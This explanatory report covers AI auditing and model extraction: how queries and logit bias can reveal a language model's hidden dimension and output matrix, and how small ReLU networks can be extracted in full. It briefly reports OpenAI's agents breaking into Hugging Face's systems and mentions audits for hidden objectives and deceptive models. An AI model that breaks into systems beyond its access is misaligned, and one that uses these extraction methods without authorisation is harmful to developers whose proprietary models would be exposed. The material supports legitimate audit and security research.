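# How much an AI auditor can learn about a model's secrets through queries, and how audit outputs can be limited

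## What auditors can see and what developers want to keep secret

An AI audit is a structured test of an AI system by someone who did not build it. The auditor might check whether a model treats two groups of people differently, lies to its users, or can help with a cyberattack. Auditors include contractors, regulators, government institutes and, if states ever sign an AI treaty, foreign inspectors. The developer is the company or state body that holds the model. Some places are starting to require audits by law. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules.

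An audit is meant to reach a verdict, but each answer to a test question also reveals a little about the model, and a few million answers can reveal a lot. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, cost aside. This is one reason developers limit access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes auditors asking for more access and companies resisting, citing trade secrets and privacy. In a recent example it gives, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information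 from their report.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software first splits the prompt into tokens. The layers of the network then turn the whole sequence into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this vector by the output matrix, a table of weights with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one raw score, or logit, for each token that could come next. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, with $g(p)$ for the hidden vector that the network computes from prompt $p$ and $\mathbf{W}$ for the output matrix:

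$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\cdot g(p), \qquad P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps.

Suppose a model's vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The natural logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which have the same spacing as the logits. Adding 5 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so someone who sees all the probabilities can work out the logits except for a constant added to all of them.

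In real models, the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA models, which have 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. The output matrix of the 7-billion-weight version has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million weights, a little under 2 per cent of the model.

| What the interface returns | What the auditor receives at each step | Usual label |
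|---|---|---|
| Text | One token | Black-box |
| Top-K logprobs | K tokens with a log-probability for each, often with K around 5 | Grey-box |
| Full logits | 32,000 scores | Grey-box |
| Activations | 4,096 numbers for each layer on view | Grey-box |
| Gradients | Up to one number for each of 7 billion weights | White-box |
| Weights | All 7 billion, once | White-box |

Activations are the intermediate values inside the network, and the hidden vector is the last set of them. A gradient measures how much an output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. Auditors use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail.

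Commercial interfaces reveal much less than the bottom row of the table. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose interface returned every logit. Many returned logprobs for only the few most likely tokens, a practice known as top-K truncation, and let the user add a number to the scores of chosen tokens, a setting OpenAI called logit bias. OpenAI's version covered up to 300 tokens and allowed values from −100 to 100. Logit bias has legitimate uses, such as stopping a model from producing a particular word, but it also lets a user push a token that truncation would have hidden into the visible list. In the three-token example, adding 2 to the last token's score raises its probability from 9 to 42 per cent, level with the first. Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the scores their extraction needed.

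### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The labels in the table come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can choose the system's inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals, such as probabilities or activations. With white-box access, the auditor can see everything, including the weights, and can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples).

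Measuring discrimination is a typical black-box task. Goyal and colleagues simulated an auditor who had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and let the auditor make between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Extra queries and a larger analysis model improved the estimate more than access to the classifier's internals did, so for this task a developer can keep the model closed with little loss in audit quality.

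Grey-box access can help an auditor detect lies. The auditor trains a small network, called a probe, to tell honest replies from lies. Goyal and colleagues tested this on four language models of 24 to 72 billion weights. They started with the reply text alone, then added the word probabilities, and then added hidden layers one at a time. The first layer they added mattered most. When they tested the probes on kinds of lie absent from their training, more access did not always help.

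White-box access helps auditors search for dormant abilities, for example. A model may refuse to explain how to make a toxin because it lacks the knowledge, or only because its safety training taught it to refuse. An auditor can find out which reason applies by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing.

Papers draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box and reserve the white-box label for auditors who can also change the formula that training minimises. Casper and colleagues also describe an in-between case, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.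 It is therefore hard to judge leakage from an audit's label without knowing exactly what the interface returned.

Auditors want access to more than a model's text outputs, partly because sampled answers cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Another reason, which Casper and colleagues point out, is that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which the team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while the team that could only send queries did not.

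### What developers protect

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), higher levels of assurance will probably require access to logits, activations or weights, or the ability to modify the model, and this access could expose valuable property to leaks, theft or sabotage. Different kinds of property can leak in different ways.

The weights are the most obvious secret. They hold the result of the whole training run, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for guarding them: they are expensive to produce, and they would help someone plan an attack on the system.

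A model's architecture is the design its weights fit into, including the number and width of its layers and the operations they use. A frontier model has a huge number of weights, but much of its architecture could be described on one page, so even a slow leak can reveal it completely. Developers say little about it. Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety.

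An outsider can copy a model's abilities without either of these by collecting enough questions and answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an attacker with a budget of $B$ queries who sends prompts $x_i$ to a target model $M$, stores the pairs $(x_i, M(x_i))$ and trains a substitute to reproduce them. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. An audit that puts thousands of hard, well-chosen questions to a model produces a data set of the same form, whatever the auditor intended.

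A reasoning trace is the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem. It contains intermediate steps that the final answer omits, so it is more useful than the answer for training a copy of the model. It can also help an auditor tell whether a model was unable to do a dangerous task or held back. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the raw trace as black-box access, alongside ordinary text, although a developer may worry more about revealing reasoning traces than a few log-probabilities.

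Models can also reproduce some of their training text nearly word for word, and that text may include private details or copyrighted documents. Such a leak often harms the person whose email or medical history was in the data, rather than the developer or the auditor.

The make-up of the training set can become known even if none of its text does. Charnock and colleagues list what an auditor might ask for: the proportions of different kinds of data, the split between real and synthetic text, the filtering rules, and the contractors who supplied human-written examples. Competitors would like to know all of this. Whether a particular person's data was included can also be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the set has learned the diagnosis.

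Audits also create new secrets. An evaluator who finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards has information that an attacker would want, and Charnock and colleagues count such findings among the risks of deeper access.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two ways a copy of a model can be good, which reports of "stolen" models often confuse. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original. Suppose a spam filter sorts 90 of 100 test messages correctly. A copy that sorts all 100 correctly is more accurate than the original but agrees with it on only 90. A copy that makes the same ten mistakes as the original and no others has 90 per cent accuracy and perfect fidelity on these messages.

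Fidelity in this sense depends on which inputs one tests. Its strictest form is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original agree on every possible input, including nonsense that no user would type. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" for this stricter goal, which is far harder to reach than good results on ordinary tasks.

Someone who steals a model to build a cheap competing product wants an accurate copy, preferably without the original's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this kind of theft with reconnaissance, where the thief uses the copy to prepare an attack on the original. For reconnaissance, the copy should reproduce the original's mistakes, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original too. A copy that closely matches the original's confidence also helps in testing whether a given record was in the training data.

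An auditor who copied a model's behaviour perfectly would still not know its original weights. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues study, doubling every weight leading into a neuron and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the outputs exactly the same. So does reordering the neurons within a layer. Many different sets of weights therefore produce identical behaviour, and an auditor cannot tell them apart with any number of queries. This gives the developer little protection, because a functionally equivalent network would do everything the original does.

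### Auditors who cannot keep a secret

Secrets can leak without anyone trying to steal them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) rates threats to remote evaluations on two scales from 1 to 5, one for the resources behind the threat and one for how far it depends on somebody's intent. An access key accidentally posted in public scores 1 on both. The paper also considers an evaluator who carelessly stores login details in an unsecured repository. The auditor's saved results are a risk too, because anyone who finds a million logged answers can make as much use of them as the auditor can.

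An auditor who also works for a rival is harder to guard against, because secrets may leak without any document being shared. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. A similar worry arose in June 2025, when Meta made a deal with Scale AI, a supplier that prepared training data for Meta, Google and OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported concern that Meta might gain a view of its rivals' work, and that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. An audit firm that took a large investment from one of its clients would face the same suspicion from the others.

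Intruders can also use an auditor's access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a few dozen organisations. Members of a private online forum were using it the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model using details from a data breach at another company. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity reached beyond the contractor's systems. A security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought a leak was close to inevitable, since thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. The reports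 describe people using the model, not taking its weights, but while their access lasted they could extract anything that queries can reveal to a patient user.

An inspector from a rival state is the hardest case. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study how a "Prover", such as a government, could convince a "Verifier" that it is following agreed rules without exposing weights, algorithms or data. They note that checking only public products would miss systems the Prover never released, and that a dishonest Prover might recognise the test questions and fake the answers. The inspector therefore needs access that brings it closer to the secrets. Tlaie and Farrell expect states to resist on-site evaluations for fear of espionage. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),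 would oblige its inspecting agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". A foreign intelligence service has much less to fear from breaking such a promise than a contractor, who can lose clients or face a lawsuit. It could also gather what it wants through questions that look like ordinary tests, so the inspected state would have to rely on limits to what the answers contain.

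## Recovering a model's hidden dimension and last layer from its scores

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues, with OpenAI's permission, copied the last layer of two commercial language models by sending ordinary queries, for less than $20 in total. They used the scores that the models gave to possible next tokens to work out each model's hidden dimension and then its output matrix. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness at about the same time, and were more interested in how auditors could use it.

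### Counting the directions in the scores

A model computes its tens of thousands of scores from a hidden vector of only a few thousand numbers. So however many prompts a user sends, the score vectors have at most as many independent directions as the hidden vector has entries. A user who collects enough score vectors can count these directions.

A toy model with five tokens, A to E, and a hidden dimension of two shows how this works. The table gives its output matrix, one row per token, and its scores for three prompts whose hidden vectors are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (5, −1). For example, token D's score for the first prompt is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

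| Token | Row of the output matrix | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | −1 | 11 |
| E | (−1, 2) | −1 | 5 | −7 |

An outsider sees only the last three columns. In every row, the third of these equals twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would add another column that is a weighted sum of the first two of these. Since two columns are enough to build all the others, the hidden dimension is two.

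In general, let $l$ be the number of tokens, $h$ the hidden dimension and $n$ the number of prompts. Put the score vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$, and the hidden vectors side by side as the columns of $\mathbf{H}$. Then

$$\underset{l\times n}{\mathbf{Q}} \;=\; \underset{l\times h}{\mathbf{W}}\;\underset{h\times n}{\mathbf{H}}$$

The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns. A product's rank can't exceed that of either factor, so the rank of $\mathbf{Q}$ is at most $h$. It equals $h$ as long as the prompts produce hidden vectors that span all $h$ dimensions and the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are linearly independent, which Carlini and colleagues expected of nearly any real model.

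Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others and the rank looks larger than it is. Singular value decomposition, a standard routine in numerical software, handles this. It finds the directions in which a set of vectors spreads out and computes a singular value for each one, which measures how far the vectors spread in that direction. For the three columns of the toy model, the singular values are 16, about 7.7 and 0. If the interface had returned −7.1 instead of −7 for token E in the last column, the third value would be about 0.03, still far below the other two. Carlini and colleagues sort the singular values from largest to smallest and look for the largest ratio between neighbours. The hidden dimension is the number of values before that drop.

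The user has to send more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions. Otherwise, each prompt's column of scores adds a new direction, and there is no drop in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues showed this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. At 1,024 and 1,536 prompts, all the singular values were large. Past 2,048 prompts, the number of large values stopped growing. Scores for any set of tokens somewhat larger than the hidden dimension are enough, so finding the dimension takes far fewer scores than finding the matrix, which requires the whole vocabulary.

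A grey-box auditor who receives every logit can measure the model's hidden dimension without further techniques. Each token of an answer comes with its own score vector, so a little over 8,192 tokens of answers would in principle be enough for a model as wide as the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA. An ordinary test session produces far more text than that.

### The output matrix, up to an unknown square matrix

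The same decomposition also reveals the output matrix $\mathbf{W}$ up to an unknown linear transformation. It writes $\mathbf{Q}$ as $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{\Sigma}$ holds the singular values. Carlini and colleagues prove that the columns of $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}$ before the drop in singular values equal $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}$ for some $h \times h$ matrix $\mathbf{G}$, which the user does not learn.

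The toy model shows why $\mathbf{G}$ stays hidden. Suppose the outsider simply takes the first two score columns as the output matrix, so that token A has the row (3, 1), token B has (1, 3), and so on. With the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) for the three prompts, this matrix reproduces every score in the table. It is the true matrix multiplied by

$$\mathbf{G} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

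and any other invertible $\mathbf{G}$ would have fitted as well, because $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{H} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G})(\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{H})$. Scores depend only on the product of the two factors, so they can't show where one factor ends and the other begins.

Carlini and colleagues prove that the structure of the rest of the network can't completely determine the output matrix. The layers of a transformer, the usual design for language models, read from a running vector and add their results to it. If someone rotated everything the layers write and undid the rotation wherever a layer reads, the model would have a different output matrix but give the same answers to every query. Stretching the vector would usually change the answers, because most models contain normalisation layers that rescale it to a fixed length. In theory, then, a user could recover the matrix up to a rotation or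 reflection. That leaves about $h^2/2$ unknown numbers, compared with $h^2$ for an arbitrary $\mathbf{G}$.

Recovering $\mathbf{G}$ up to a rotation takes many queries and a lot of computing time for large models. If every hidden vector has the same length, the vectors lie on a sphere, and the output matrix turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. Someone who works out the ellipsoid's shape from the scores knows $\mathbf{G}$ except for the rotation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with a million weights and a hidden dimension of 64. The number of score vectors required grows with the square of the hidden dimension. At September 2025 prices, they estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 model and more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo.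 The computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the time by 64. By their rough extrapolation, a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years.

For LLaMA 65B, the output matrix has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million weights, which is 0.4 per cent of the total. The unknown $\mathbf{G}$ accounts for 67 million of those numbers, so the scores determine only about 195 million. In the 7-billion-weight version, the output matrix holds nearly 2 per cent of the weights. This share shrinks as models grow because the output matrix grows in proportion to the hidden dimension, while each of the other layers grows with its square. The method recovers only this layer because the steps before it are not a plain matrix multiplication.

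### Rebuilding full scores from a few log-probabilities

Since commercial interfaces didn't return full score vectors, both groups first had to rebuild them, which they did with logit bias.

Take the most likely token for a prompt as a reference and call it $R$. To learn about some hidden token $i$, add a bias $B$ to its score, large enough to bring it into the visible list. The interface then returns a logprob for each of the two, $y_R$ and $y_i$. A logprob is a score minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary. The bias changes that sum in a way the user can't see, but the sum is the same for both tokens, so it cancels when the user subtracts one logprob from the other:

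$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

(The paper by Carlini and colleagues has a minus as the last sign, but its definitions give a plus.) Suppose the toy model's interface shows only the two most likely tokens. For the first prompt these are D and C, so E is hidden. Adding 10 to E's score raises it from −1 to 9, and the interface then shows E with a logprob of about −0.03 and D with about −4.03. D's logprob minus E's is −4, and adding the bias of 10 gives 6, which is D's original lead over E.

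With five visible tokens, each query compares four hidden tokens with the reference token $R$. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the user needs a few thousand prompts. This leaves only the score of $R$ unknown, and Carlini and colleagues set it to zero because no probability depends on it.

Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost of their queries by giving one token such a large bias that the model produced it repeatedly, and giving four other tokens a smaller bias, enough for their scores to be returned. Each repetition acted as a new, longer prompt and returned four more scores, but the user paid the fixed charge for a query only once. OpenAI's interface didn't always give the same answer to the same query, so Finlayson's group modelled it as several slightly different copies of the model and assumed four copies in their cost estimates. To tell the copies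 apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query, because the gap between those tokens' scores differed from copy to copy. They estimated that this raised the cost of mapping a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from about $500 to about $2,700.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the approach on interfaces that return less information. Suppose an interface shows only the top token's logprob and lets the user either lower a token's score by 1 or leave it alone. In the toy model's first prompt, D has a probability of 66 per cent. Lowering C's score by 1 raises that to 77 per cent, from which the user can calculate that C's probability was 24 per cent. Even without any logprobs, a user can raise a token's bias until the model starts to choose it. In the toy model, E overtakes D at a bias of 6, and a user can approximate that number by repeatedly halving the range of possible biases.

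| What the interface allows | Bits of precision in the recovered scores | Queries per score |
|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs and logit bias | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| One logprob and a bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1 |
| Logit bias only, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10 |
| Logit bias only, many tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The last row is the most worrying for a developer. Recovering the scores took about fifteen times as many queries when every probability was hidden but logit bias was kept, and the results were still accurate enough to use. Each answer carries limited information when it shows only the chosen token, which sets a minimum number of queries for any method. Carlini and colleagues calculate that their best version, at 3.7 queries per score, is within about a factor of two of that minimum.

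### What the two groups recovered

Carlini and colleagues first ran the method on six open models, where they could check the result. It correctly gave 4,096 and 8,192 for the 7- and 65-billion-weight versions of LLaMA. It was also right for Pythia-6.9B, and one short for Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. The only clear miss was GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, for which it gave 757 instead of 768. The model hardly uses eleven of its directions, and at normal numerical precision their singular values are too small to distinguish from rounding error. To judge the recovered output matrices, the researchers chose the best possible $\mathbf{G}$ and measured the typical remaining error per weight. This error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a matrix of random starting values.

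They then turned to five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | found but not published | $200 | $2,000 or more (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | found but not published | $800 | $8,000 or more (estimate) |

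OpenAI confirmed all five hidden dimensions. Carlini and colleagues extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage, with a typical error below 0.0007 per weight, and deleted the data afterwards. They did not extract the gpt-3.5-turbo matrices, in order to protect the weights, so the prices for those are extrapolations. The paper's abstract puts the gpt-3.5-turbo matrix at under $2,000, lower than either figure in its table. Although the prices are low, the attack needs many queries, up to 20 million for ada's matrix and up to 40 million for babbage's.

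The scores also revealed which kind of normalisation layer two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, use, a detail OpenAI had not published. The two common kinds are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm removes one direction from the hidden vector, then adds a fixed offset. Subtracting the average score vector from each score vector cancels this offset, so the number of directions the scores span falls by one. With RMSNorm, the number stays the same. It fell by one for both ada and babbage, so both use LayerNorm.

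Without help from OpenAI, Finlayson's group collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only add directions, which raises the estimate. About 500 corrupted outputs could explain the difference. The guess is weaker than it looks, because babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and the measured range includes 4,608, which is a multiple of 512 like 1,536. Carlini and colleagues know the hidden dimension of the versions they tested but agreed not to publish it.

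A model's hidden dimension gives a rough idea of its total size. Finlayson's group noted that most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights, and inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo uses a similar number for each token. It could have many more in total if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in someone learning the last layer. They thought the result mattered because nobody had previously extracted precise weights from a deployed model of this kind, and because it might help someone find a better attack.

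### Identifying models and detecting silent changes

Score vectors can help an auditor check whether the model that a company tested is the one it now sells. Every model's output matrix confines its scores to a particular set of directions, and two models almost never share the same set. Suppose someone claims that the toy model gave tokens A to E the scores 3, 1, 4, 5 and 0. The scores of A and B fix the hidden vector at (3, 1), which would give E a score of −1, not 0, so the toy model can't have produced these scores.

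Finlayson's group tested this on Pythia-70M, an open model whose makers published many snapshots from its training. They took one full score vector from the snapshot at step 120,000 and tried to build it from the directions of each of several snapshots and related models. This worked only for the snapshot that had produced the vector, not for the ones just before and after. An auditor can run this test without knowing the prompt, and without the weights if the interface returns enough to map the directions.

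Repeating the measurement over time can reveal unannounced updates. If the same prompt gets different scores but the directions stay the same, something other than the last layer has changed, such as a hidden instruction added to every prompt or another part of the network. If the directions change too, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, should produce a result between these two, because it changes a weight matrix in only a few directions. Finlayson's group describe how an auditor might look for this result but don't give an efficient method.

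Once an auditor has mapped the directions, each later check takes far fewer queries. In the toy model, the scores of A and B are enough to calculate the other three. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the map reduces the number of queries needed for a full score vector from about 25,000 to about 800. One group could also make the map and share it with many others.

The test is better at showing that two models are the same than that they differ. A company that secretly resells an open model would be caught if the directions matched, but could escape by first training the model a little further. Anyone who has extracted a model's directions can also forge scores that fit them. The ellipsoid in the 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues is much harder to fake because of the costs described above. They checked outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss,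 and the model that had produced each output fitted it better than the others by several orders of magnitude. They suggest that developers could deposit the shape of their ellipsoid with a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether a model had produced a harmful answer. The third party would hold the last layer's secrets but not the rest of the model.

### Later tests on newer models and narrower interfaces

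All the OpenAI results above come from interfaces that have since changed. According to Carlini and colleagues, Google changed its interface after they reported the problem, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, mainly by limiting queries that combine logit bias with logprobs. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not exposed. But *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's interface as offering logit bias and the logprob of the top token, which a user could combine to find any other token's logprob by binary search.

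The closest later replication, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), uses less access. Ellis, Wang and colleagues assume an interface that returns one logprob for each token the model produces and accepts no logit bias, which they say is now the norm. They send strange mixtures of scripts and symbols, so that the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and sample up to a million answers to each of up to 20,000 prompts. They keep the tokens that came up under nearly all the prompts, arrange their logprobs in a matrix and look for the drop as before.

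On 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights, the estimate was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. On the hardest cases, which included Llama and Qwen models, it was off by 49 to 64 per cent, probably because even a million samples per prompt produced too few shared tokens. To get within 30 per cent, the method needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias attack. The median was about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Measuring a small model with logit bias cost a few dollars, so withdrawing it has made the measurement much more expensive and less accurate.

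A user may not need probabilities if the interface reveals the order of the tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, replaced each score with its rank, from most to least likely, and applied the same decomposition. On Pythia-70M, the singular values still dropped right after the 512th, matching the model's hidden dimension, and the result approximated the output matrix. An interface that lets users ban tokens also reveals the ranking, because a user can repeatedly ban the top token and ask again. But the approximation is coarse and needs very long lists. For Pythia-70M, a list of about 370 tokens was enough to distinguish the model from a close relative in half the cases, while approximating the output matrix more closely than the relative's own matrix did took roughly 16,000. With lists between these lengths, an auditor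 could confirm a model's identity without learning its last layer.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding to recover the one number per prompt that the 2024 methods leave open, with only logit bias and the chosen tokens. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the gaps between the values they can store widen as the values grow. In the usual 32-bit format, the gap doubles at 32. A tiny bias that decides which of two tokens is chosen at scores near 31.9 may vanish in the rounding at 32, so the choice depends on the size of the scores as well as the difference between them. Using this effect, Chen and Gong recovered the whole output matrix, up to the usual $\mathbf{G}$, of a pretrained model with 260,000 weights, 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64. Each prompt took about 14,300 token choices. They ran the model on their own server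 under fixed conditions. In a separate test, the scores shifted slightly when the batch size changed, so a busy commercial service would be a harder target.

The three 2026 papers that measured hidden dimensions or output matrices all used open models. The newest commercial models in this literature appear in a smaller experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. It uses the same constant that softmax subtracts from every score. They try values for the constant until adding it back turns all 20 logprobs from a single call into numbers that a given format can store. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 compute their scores in a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit one. The number format is a minor secret compared with the output matrix, but one query is enough to learn it.

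## How far queries reach into the rest of the network

The methods above recover nothing beyond the output matrix. Some simpler models are little more than one weighted sum, and a few queries reveal all their weights. Researchers have extended weight recovery to small deep networks and to isolated pieces of language models, but no published attack recovers a language model's inner layers through its ordinary text interface.

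### Models that leak every weight

Logistic regression, a common method for tasks such as spam filtering, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and turns the sum into a probability. With inputs $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad \log\frac{P}{1-P} = w\cdot x+b$$

The second formula turns each probability into a linear equation. A model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to find them. Suppose a model with two inputs returns 27 per cent for the query (0, 0), 73 per cent for (1, 0) and 88 per cent for (0, 1). The formula gives −1, 1 and 2, so the bias is −1 and the weights are 2 and 3.

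Tramèr and colleagues published this equation-solving attack in 2016. Xian, Hong and Ding point out in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) that it works on any model that passes a weighted sum through a known function. If the service returns only yes or no, an outsider can't set up the equations and has to search for the inputs where the answer flips.

### Finding the bends in a ReLU network

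Each neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum and passes it through an activation function. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU neuron's output is flat on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. A ReLU network's output is therefore made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever some neuron's sum crosses zero.

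In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these bends to extract networks with several layers. Take a network with one neuron, $f(x) = 3\cdot\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$. The neuron's sum is zero at the point (1, 1). An outsider who finds this point, by looking for a change of slope along a line, can measure the size of the bend in any direction $\Delta$ with three queries:

$$\frac{f(X+\varepsilon\Delta)+f(X-\varepsilon\Delta)-2f(X)}{\varepsilon}$$

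With a step $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the result is 6 along the first input, 3 along the second and 3 along both together. The first weight is therefore twice as large in magnitude as the second. They have opposite signs, because the combined result is 6 − 3 rather than 6 + 3. The outsider then knows the weights up to scale and one overall sign. The scale doesn't matter, since the next layer can compensate for it. The sign determines which side of the bend the neuron is active on. The sign is easy to see with one neuron but hard to see in a deep network, where many other neurons add their own slopes.

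Once the first layer is known, the outsider can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer the same way. The 2020 method needed exponential time to find the signs, so it became impractical for larger networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) gave a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The largest network in its examples had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights.

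Nearly all these attacks assumed that the outsider already knew the number and width of the layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, running part of the attack for each guess until a numerical test succeeds, which first happens at the correct width. They recovered the architecture and weights of every network they tried. For the first network in the table, this took about as many queries as when the architecture was known.

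| Inputs, hidden layers, outputs | Weights | Queries | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 0.28 million | 19 seconds |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 0.56 million | 59 seconds |
| 784-64-64-10 | 54,912 | 8.4 million | 44 minutes |

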